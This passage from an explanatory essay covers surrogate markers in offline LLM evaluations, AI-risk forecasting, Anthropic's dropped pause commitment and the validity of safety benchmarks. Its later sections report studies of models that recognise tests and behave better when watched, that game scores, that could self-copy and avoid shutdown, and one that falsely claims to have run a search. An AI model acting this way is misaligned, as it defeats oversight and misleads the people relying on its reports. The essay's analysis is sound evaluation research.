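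Some of this flatness may be an artefact, because random error in the trials' results also flattens such a line. Bernard and colleagues try to rule this out with a second graph, which plots the prediction error against the measured effect. But its slope always equals the first graph's slope minus 1, so it adds no information. The average shortfall is more reliable evidence, since random error in the trials would not push all the predictions down.

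The method did make estimates more precise, with standard errors on average 52% as large as those of the trials' own long-run estimates. Matching that precision without the method would take nearly four times as many participants. The extra precision comes from assuming that the markers capture the whole effect, as it did with the tumour features in the dispute over breast screening.

### Does the error grow with time?

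Bernard later studied, for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, how quickly predictions get worse as they reach further ahead. He used eight of the nine trials, with forecasts reaching 1 to 20 years ahead.

Comparing short forecasts with long ones can mislead, because people may attempt long forecasts only when the question is easy. Bernard therefore compared forecasts of the same result made from different amounts of data. For example, one forecast of deworming's effect on income after ten years might use the first two years of data, and another the first six. He also added 0.047 standard deviations to every forecast, because the forecasts were too low by that amount on average.

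The squared error grew by an estimated 0.0009 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are also consistent with no growth. If the typical error starts at 0.13 standard deviations, ten more years would increase it to about 0.16 at the central estimate and 0.22 at the upper limit.

Bernard then asked how much weight a forecast deserves if its squared error keeps growing at this rate. He imagined someone who expects a programme to have no effect until she sees evidence, and whose uncertainty about it matches the spread of true effects in the trials, a variance of 0.054. The weight she should give a forecast t years ahead is

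weight = 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.0009t)

Someone using the prediction should give about 75% weight to an effect predicted 20 years ahead, but only about 10% to one predicted 561 years ahead. If the error grows at the upper limit of the confidence interval instead, the weight falls to 10% after 158 years. If the error's growth speeds up or slows down over time, the fall to 10% could take anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years. Bernard calls the assumption of steady growth "heroic", and 20 years of data can't support any of these figures.

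Even the results within 20 years may be too favourable. Researchers are more likely to follow up a trial for many years if its early effects were large, and such trials may be easier to predict. Bernard also needed the true results to remove the average shortfall, so someone forecasting the effects of a new kind of programme would not know how much to add.

### Offline tests of AI products

Software companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, giving the new version to a random share of users and the old version to the rest. These experiments are often too short to measure what the company most wants to know, such as whether customers stay. *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) develops methods for estimating long-term effects from the many short-run measurements that online platforms collect.

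Companies that build products on large language models would often like to skip the A/B test. They can instead run a new version on a set of test questions and have another language model grade the answers. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when a better grade is enough to justify releasing the new version to everyone. The paper uses the example of a customer-support assistant. The offline test measures whether each reply would solve the customer's problem, while the true endpoint is whether real customers' problems stay solved for a week without human help.

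Developers usually validate an offline test by checking that the model's grades agree with human graders' grades. Agreement can show that the grades are accurate, but not that a product change that improves them will solve more customers' problems. To learn that, a company needs to test for trial-level association, treating each past product change as one trial.

### Why Prentice's criterion is not enough

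Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion can hold perfectly within every experiment while the trial-level association is zero, and that the reverse can also happen. For the first half of the proof, he imagines four equally common kinds of change:

| Effect on the marker | Value of one marker point to users | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
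| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each experiment, the change affects users only through the marker, so Prentice's criterion holds. But a change that raises the marker by 2 is exactly as likely to harm users as one that raises it by 1. The example requires a marker that is good for users in some experiments and bad in others, as time spent in an app can be. People may spend more time in an app because it has become more useful, or because a new menu has made things harder to find.

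For the other half, he imagines changes that raise the marker and the outcome by the same amount, while both also vary randomly from user to user. The effect on the marker then perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, but only when both are averaged over many users. Among users with the same marker value, those with the new version still do better than those with the old one, so Prentice's criterion fails.

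A company usually can't check Prentice's criterion for an offline test. The offline test scores answers to prepared questions, while the A/B test tracks real customers, so the company doesn't have both measurements for the same person.

### How noise hides a good marker

A company can estimate the trial-level R-squared from its past changes, but random error in both tests makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

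observed R² = true R² × reliability of the offline test × reliability of the A/B test

Reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured effects, which includes the noise. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the offline score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. In the A/B tests, the true effects and the noise each have a variance of 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the company will measure 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 and may abandon a useful offline score.

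The remedy is to subtract the known variance of the noise before calculating R-squared, much as Daniels and Hughes allowed for random error in HIV trials. The corrected figure is right on average in large samples, but the typical error was still about 0.17 in simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal.

Noise created a false relationship in the simulated cancer-screening trials because both measurements came from the same people. An offline test and an A/B test normally use separate data. But if a company grades the same conversations that its A/B test measures, the errors may be correlated, and the correction then makes the estimate worse. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 made a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 0.98.

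### When to release without an A/B test

Schultzberg uses the relationship to set a rule for releasing changes, based on a version of the surrogate threshold effect from cancer research. The company releases a change if its offline score improves enough that it has at most a 10% chance of failing to help users. It drops the change if the score falls enough that it has at most a 10% chance of helping. The company runs A/B tests on changes that fall between these thresholds.

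| True R-squared | Improvement needed for release (points) | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even an excellent marker therefore replaces fewer than half of the experiments in this example. The percentages would differ for another product because they depend on how much the changes vary and how precisely the company measures them.

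The rule can be unsafe if, for example, the grading model is slightly worse at recognising good answers from the new version than from the old one. Schultzberg calculates that a 3-point difference could make a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25. Adding test questions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Combining different kinds of change can also create a false relationship. Suppose that rewording the assistant's instructions usually barely changes the marker or the outcome, while replacing the underlying model usually improves both. Across all changes, the marker will seem to predict the outcome, even if it doesn't predict which rewordings help. Schultzberg constructs an example in which R-squared is zero within each of two groups but 0.81 across both groups combined. He recommends defining the intervention class before looking at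 the data.

The rule can also fail when the estimate of R-squared is correct. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a different, weaker relationship that nobody had identified. The company estimated the overall R-squared almost exactly, but 26% of the changes it released failed to help users, when the rule was supposed to keep that figure below 10%.

### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, he had 183 pairs of headlines. A language model, GPT-4o mini, graded how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The true endpoint was how often people clicked.

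Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise could hide only about a third of any relationship. After correcting for noise, R-squared was still only 0.023. Under the rule, a new headline could be used without an A/B test only if its grade rose by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. All 183 headlines therefore went to an A/B test.

This is weak evidence about offline tests in general, because the grades measured clarity, and a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. A test designed to predict clicks might have done much better. The 183 pairs also covered ten kinds of change, with too few of each to rule out a relationship within any one kind. The result does show that a company can use the rule to identify a useless marker when it has real outcomes to compare the marker with.

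### Random audits

A company that starts to trust its offline test will run A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, and release the high-scoring ones without checking whether they help. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests are consistent with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the changes released without one.

His remedy is to choose some of the high-scoring changes at random and run A/B tests on them anyway. Choosing at random makes the tested changes representative of everything the company releases. The tests need not delay a release, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

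Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period, the largest improvements in the offline score helped users less, and eventually harmed them. This might happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help users.

Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four periods, and went back to testing every change. The average number of failed releases after the relationship broke down fell from 59 to 23.

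Auditing 40% of releases takes many experiments, and Schultzberg does not settle what rate is best. A company that releases many changes can audit a smaller share and still collect enough results. One that releases few has to audit most of them, but skipping those audits would have saved it few experiments anyway. Either company can find out within weeks whether an audited change helped its customers, whereas nobody could audit an AI safety evaluation against catastrophe in this way.

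## Intermediate goals and forecastable indicators in AI strategy, 2021–2026

People who fund AI policy work choose their markers without any such audit. Luke Muehlhauser ran AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2021 he wrote that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

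This limited what he could fund. He supported a few goals that seemed clearly worthwhile, such as some research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers want. Much of the remaining money went to training people and to research on which goals to pursue.

One reader, who had helped governments with long-term planning, replied that hardly anyone had tried the obvious methods, such as listing plausible goals and testing them against different scenarios. He had found it fairly easy to identify good goals himself, such as making sure that people with power over AI are well equipped to make good decisions in a crisis. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already share its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the reader's example, although some who objected to it thought it unimportant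 rather than harmful.

### Polling people who work on AI governance

In late 2022 Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The survey defined an intermediate goal as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk, more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. A comparable goal in global health would be to develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines. By this definition, getting labs to run dangerous-capability evaluations is an intermediate goal, while a grant to one group of testers is an intervention.

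In the survey, Rethink Priorities asked people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals, what their overall plan was for getting through the arrival of advanced AI, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. It announced the survey in March 2023 but kept the results in a shared folder that readers had to ask to see. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because so many people had asked for access that the folder reached the limit on individual sharing. Readers must still follow a policy on sharing the contents.

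One critic argued that a survey was the wrong way to find out which goals are valuable. He wanted researchers to start from the end goal, such as not dying because of AI, work backwards to what would have to happen first, and then have others criticize the result. He accepted that a survey can show people what their colleagues think.

A rating adds little if everyone has heard the same arguments. But working backwards from an outcome can also fail, even when each step of the reasoning is plausible, as it did when cardiologists worked back from sudden death to extra heartbeats.

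Experts agree more easily on what companies should do than on what those actions will achieve. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports a survey of 50 statements, sent to 92 experts and answered by 51. *New Survey*, a summary of the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, describes overwhelming support for practices including dangerous-capability evaluations and outside audits. Someone can support these practices because they are inexpensive and sensible while doubting that they will prevent a catastrophe.

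### Scoring a question by how far it would move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried a more quantitative approach between 2022 and 2023. It looked for earlier events that would change people's minds about whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The researchers treated a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about the next year or two. Each person named events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction, typically at three successive dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how likely extinction would be if the events on it happened. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 precise questions and put them to forecasters.

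For each question, a forecaster estimated the probability of extinction, P(U); the probability of the nearer event, P(C); and the probability of extinction if the nearer event happens, P(U | C). These three determine the probability of extinction if the nearer event does not happen.

The score measures how much of the forecaster's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

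H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. The score is then

score = 1 − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))] ÷ H(P(U))

A question whose answer would leave the forecast unchanged scores 0%. Being told for certain whether extinction will happen would score 100%.

For example, one superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from their money, the vote or the internet by 2030, and would raise the extinction risk to 10% if this happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. Half of the forecaster's probability of extinction therefore came from futures where it happened. The formula gives this question a score of 25%, which is extremely high for this study.

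### The questions that scored highest

The researchers scored a small selection of the questions with eight superforecasters and most of the same questions with 11 concerned experts. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives the average scores for seven questions, including the top two in each group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It is aligned if it reliably does what people intend.

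| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
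| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The ranking is fragile. The forecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. If that event happened, the superforecasters would multiply their risk estimates by 13 on average, but one would multiply by 100 and the other seven by an average of about 1. The top score also depended on one forecaster's strong opinion. Within each group, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions' scores.

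When seven of the superforecasters later worked through combinations of these events, their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier figure. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five had not changed theirs.

The researchers may also have discarded good questions. They chose most of the final questions by a quick screening, but added a few at random from the bottom half as a check. One of these, about whether AI systems would buy over $1 million of goods a year on their own, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

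There is better evidence that the interviews produced more informative questions than forecasting websites do. For dates up to 2030, the new questions scored nine times as high on average as popular ones from two such sites (P = 0.025). Leaving out the one extreme answer would reduce the new questions' average by more than a third, but it would still be well above the websites' average. However, the comparison favoured the new questions because the websites had not been trying to maximise this score.

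The two groups even disagreed about what some answers would mean. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would become more worried and the superforecasters slightly less, perhaps because the superforecasters thought such a world would probably have no AGI at all.

None of the questions in the table has reached its deadline. Some could resolve early if the event happened, but they can resolve "no" only at the deadline. One of the original 75 questions has a 2026 date and covers, among other things, whether at least three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use. The researchers left it out of the final scoring, so its answer won't show whether their highest scores were deserved. They hoped to survey participants again from 2030 to see whether their views change as predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction and four of the indicators.

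### Looking for questions that would settle the disagreement

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used the same kind of score in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to study why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

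The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible indicators and collected forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if testers found this, and the worried group would become less so if years passed without it. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from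 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

That is a small reduction for one of the best available questions, but the sceptics' low starting estimates limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a 20% chance of later putting it at 1%, because that alone would imply a risk of at least 0.2% now. The groups also disagreed about things that nobody will know by 2030. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

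People who agree on a question may still disagree on its answer. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell whether one criterion for self-copying required an AI only to start new copies when one was switched off, or to break into secure computer clusters, which is much harder.

### Does short-range accuracy show whose long-range forecast to trust?

If people who predict the next few years well also tended to agree about the risk of extinction, their record might be a reason to adopt their view. The Institute could test whether they agree with data from a forecasting tournament it had run in 2022. The tournament's median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

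By 2025, many of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. When the Institute scored the forecasts, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

Individual questions can give a different impression. Rosenberg and colleagues report that superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the experts' smaller error on a mathematics contest is weak evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction.

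Even a strong relationship between accuracy and risk forecasts would not have shown that the risk forecasts were right. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years. In the best-known competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Anyone who uses such a record to choose between forecasts for 2100 is treating short-range accuracy as a surrogate for long-range accuracy, and nobody has validated that surrogate over such a long period.

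### Predicting a catastrophe and preventing one

McCaslin and colleagues state that the links in their trees can be causal but don't have to be, and that the interviewers did not ask whether they were. A high score therefore shows, at best, that an event is a prognostic marker. Cardiologists had counted deaths among patients with extra heartbeats, but these scores reflect only forecasters' beliefs about an event that has never happened.

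One of the most informative indicators in the adversarial collaboration was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This indicator is sensible to watch because peers might change their minds after learning something new. But a publicity campaign that made them less worried would also improve the indicator, without reducing the danger.

The question about power-seeking has a more serious problem, because it resolves as "yes" only if developers try to disable the system. The concerned experts would cut their estimate of the risk by about 40% if this had not happened by 2050. A company could make a "no" more likely by never looking for power-seeking, or by finding it and leaving the system running.

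A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought extinction was more likely after a warning shot, a serious but limited incident that reveals the danger, when such an incident might frighten governments into acting. A warning shot can raise the estimated risk of extinction even if it also prompts governments to reduce that risk. Suppose, for example, that AI is hard to control in 30% of possible worlds and easy to control in the rest, and that any warning shot leads to reforms that cut the remaining risk by a quarter.

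| AI is | Share of worlds | Chance of a warning shot | Catastrophe without one | Catastrophe after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 30% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Easy to control | 70% | 10% | 2% | 1.5% |

A forecaster should put the risk at 22% after seeing a warning shot and at 8% after seeing none, because most warning shots happen in the dangerous worlds. The indicator scores 4.4%, which would place it second on the superforecasters' list. Yet preventing every warning shot while changing nothing else would raise the overall risk from 11.6% to 13.4%. The difficulty of controlling AI is a hidden common cause of both the warning shots and the outcome, which is one of the three ways the surrogate paradox can arise.

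The Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect incidents in which AI systems cut people off from money or the vote to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group had considered warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, which would have *lowered* its estimate of the risk. The two groups of worried people overlapped substantially, so a small change in the kind of incident may be enough to reverse its effect on their estimates.

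To judge a policy, forecasters would have to compare the risk if it were imposed with the risk in the same world without it. The probability of catastrophe "if the law passes" isn't enough, because a parliament may be more likely to pass a strict law after something alarming has happened. McCaslin and colleagues treat forecasts of which policies would reduce risk as a separate stage of research, to be done after the search for informative questions. Those forecasts would also be opinions, but they would at least be about the effects of policies.

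### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Some of the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration had already begun to treat political progress as a sign of safety. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

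In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company committed to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. This was clear progress for anyone whose intermediate goal was to get labs to accept written limits.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

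Adopting the commitment did not show whether the company would pause when pausing required a large sacrifice, because until then a company that means to keep its promise looks much like one that will rewrite it. Suppose an observer in 2023 thought the two kinds of company equally likely, and believed that the first was certain to make the promise and the second had an 80% chance of making it for the sake of its reputation. The announcement should have raised her confidence that the company would pause from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or 56%.

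Anthropic acted on another part of the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter security and misuse safeguards that the policy required for more dangerous models. It did so because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This is better evidence than the promise itself because it is something the company did. But the release went ahead, so it did not test the commitment to pause, and nobody knows which safeguards the company would have used without a written policy.

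The 2026 version removed the promise to pause in a close race, where it would have mattered most. A company with a large lead can pause without losing much, but a company in a close race could lose its lead by pausing, and that is also when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

Dropping the promise did not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. If only a careful company pauses, less careful competitors may overtake it, so the original promise might have increased the risk in a close race. But a company that really stopped might have persuaded others or a government to follow. People can therefore agree about what Anthropic promised and when it withdrew the promise, but still disagree about whether the promise was ever progress.

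It is much easier to find out whether a commitment lasts. A funder could have asked forecasters in September 2023 whether the commitment would still be in force three years later, and would now know the answer.

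## Safety evaluations as markers of catastrophe risk, 2024–2026

Policies like Anthropic's tie a company's safeguards to the results of tests on each new model. These results are markers, and catastrophe is the true endpoint. People can also observe an intermediate outcome, which is whether the model does harm once it is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) does not by itself reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world.

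### What a clean result shows

A safety benchmark is often a list of harmful requests. Evaluators give each one to the model and count how often it complies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, sets out three requirements for using such a test to draw conclusions about a model's behaviour in use. The test needs enough prompts to tell a real difference from chance. The prompts must represent those the model will receive in use. Finally, a model that passes must be avoiding harm in general, not just refusing the wordings on the list.

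A clean result on a safety evaluation can be weak evidence about how often a model gives harmful answers. Suppose a model does so on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and evaluators don't know which. They try 520 prompts, the number in a widely used set called AdvBench, and every answer is harmless. A model with the higher rate would produce this result 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and an observer should multiply the odds of the higher rate by that ratio. If she thought the two rates equally likely before the test, she should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%.

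The table repeats the calculation for more common and rarer harms, always comparing a rate with half that rate.

| Possible harm rates | Clean result at the higher rate | Clean result at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
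| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that a lab could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. Even if none of them shows harm, the result cannot halve the odds that a model has a given rate of harm rather than half that rate, if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, or one in 72,000. If the alternative were a model that never did any harm, the limit would fall only to about one in 144,000.

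By the same arithmetic, benchmarks are informative about common harms, and Kaur thinks people who dismiss them as worthless have overcorrected. In the first row, a result with no harmful answers cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. Even one harmful answer in 520 would be evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average.

The calculation treats every prompt as a separate trial, but real test sets contain many variations on the same request. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones. Evaluators rarely report this kind of uncertainty. In a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical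 tests when comparing results.

Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a team that adapts its approach would get harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time, and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at the rates in the table's second row. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and to measure the first, the team would have to practise on a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, labs routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed.

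The second requirement looks doubtful too. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real requests from users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But the real requests were ordinary ones, and the test prompts may be much closer to what people who intend harm would type. Researchers have no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

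These evaluations measure how often a model gives harmful answers, which is only an indirect indicator of catastrophe risk. Most harmful answers lead to no harm, but a single one could do enormous damage if it reached someone able to use it.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything other than a model's capability. They combined 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely each safety score correlated with it. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

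| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

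A developer can therefore raise several of these safety scores just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

A truthfulness score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, because a more capable model may be more truthful. But a more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it, and a truthfulness score doesn't measure that. The score could then improve while the risk of catastrophe rises, much as in the surrogate paradox.

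Newer safety tests often concern agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge results and a standard knowledge test depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 for average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe.

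A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get an official R-Judge score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. Of 18 models that completed three of them, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm scores failure at a harmful task the same as refusal, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. A score like that may get worse as models become more capable, even if they refuse just as often.

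Small samples were also misleading here. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. They had no data on real-world harm for any of the models, so they could show that the benchmarks are not interchangeable, but couldn't determine which of them, if any, predicts harm.

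### Improving a score and improving safety

Even a benchmark that predicted harm very well across models might be a poor guide to whether safety training reduces harm. If each model is a patient and safety training is a treatment, correlations across models are individual-level associations, which may not carry over to the effects of treatment.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that, for AI metrics in general, a correlation between a metric and its target does not show whether the target will keep improving as developers push the metric harder. The talk models the required relationship between metric and target on the governor of a steam engine, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. Optimising a metric is useful only while each improvement in the metric comes with a matching improvement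 in the target.

The correlation between test scores and safety can stay high long after raising the score has stopped making a model safer. Suppose a developer puts a model through ten rounds of safety training, each of which raises its test score by one point. The first eight rounds also each make the model one point safer, on a scale that nobody can observe. By then the real weaknesses are gone and the model is learning the peculiarities of the test, so the last two rounds each make it one point less safe. The correlation between score and safety across all 11 versions, including the original, is still 0.93, and a developer who relied on it would keep training.

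### Training that may teach a model to recognise tests

An experiment from 2025 shows how hard it is to tell which stage a developer has reached. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to consider a set of principles against scheming before they acted. A model is scheming if it secretly pursues aims that its developers would not want, for example by hiding what it has done. In a large collection of tests, the rate of covert misbehaviour by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4% (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*).

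After the training, though, the models' written reasoning also more often included statements that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test makes a model behave better, so they could not rule out that increased recognition explained part of the fall.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does. If training raises the share it recognises from 10% to 90% without changing either rate, misbehaviour across all the tests falls from 18.2% to 3.8%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model still misbehaves 20% of the time.

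*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model might learn to detect safety evaluations and behave differently during them without anyone intending it.

Most safety tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which ones came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Without being asked, it mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in between 1% and 27% of cases, depending on the group of alignment tests, some of which came from the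 anti-scheming study. It did the same in about 1 in 5,500 real conversations.

### Predictions checked after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a test that resembles ordinary use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. AI graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about having used a tool. After the model's release, the same graders counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. This is one of the few safety tests whose results anyone has compared with a model's behaviour after release.

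When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only forbidden content. In those categories, it was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while the new method was right 92% of the time. These figures come from nine categories and a handful of releases, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

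On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so anyone who knew the previous model's rates could also have produced a high correlation.

Their worst prediction was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and falsely reports that it ran a search. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

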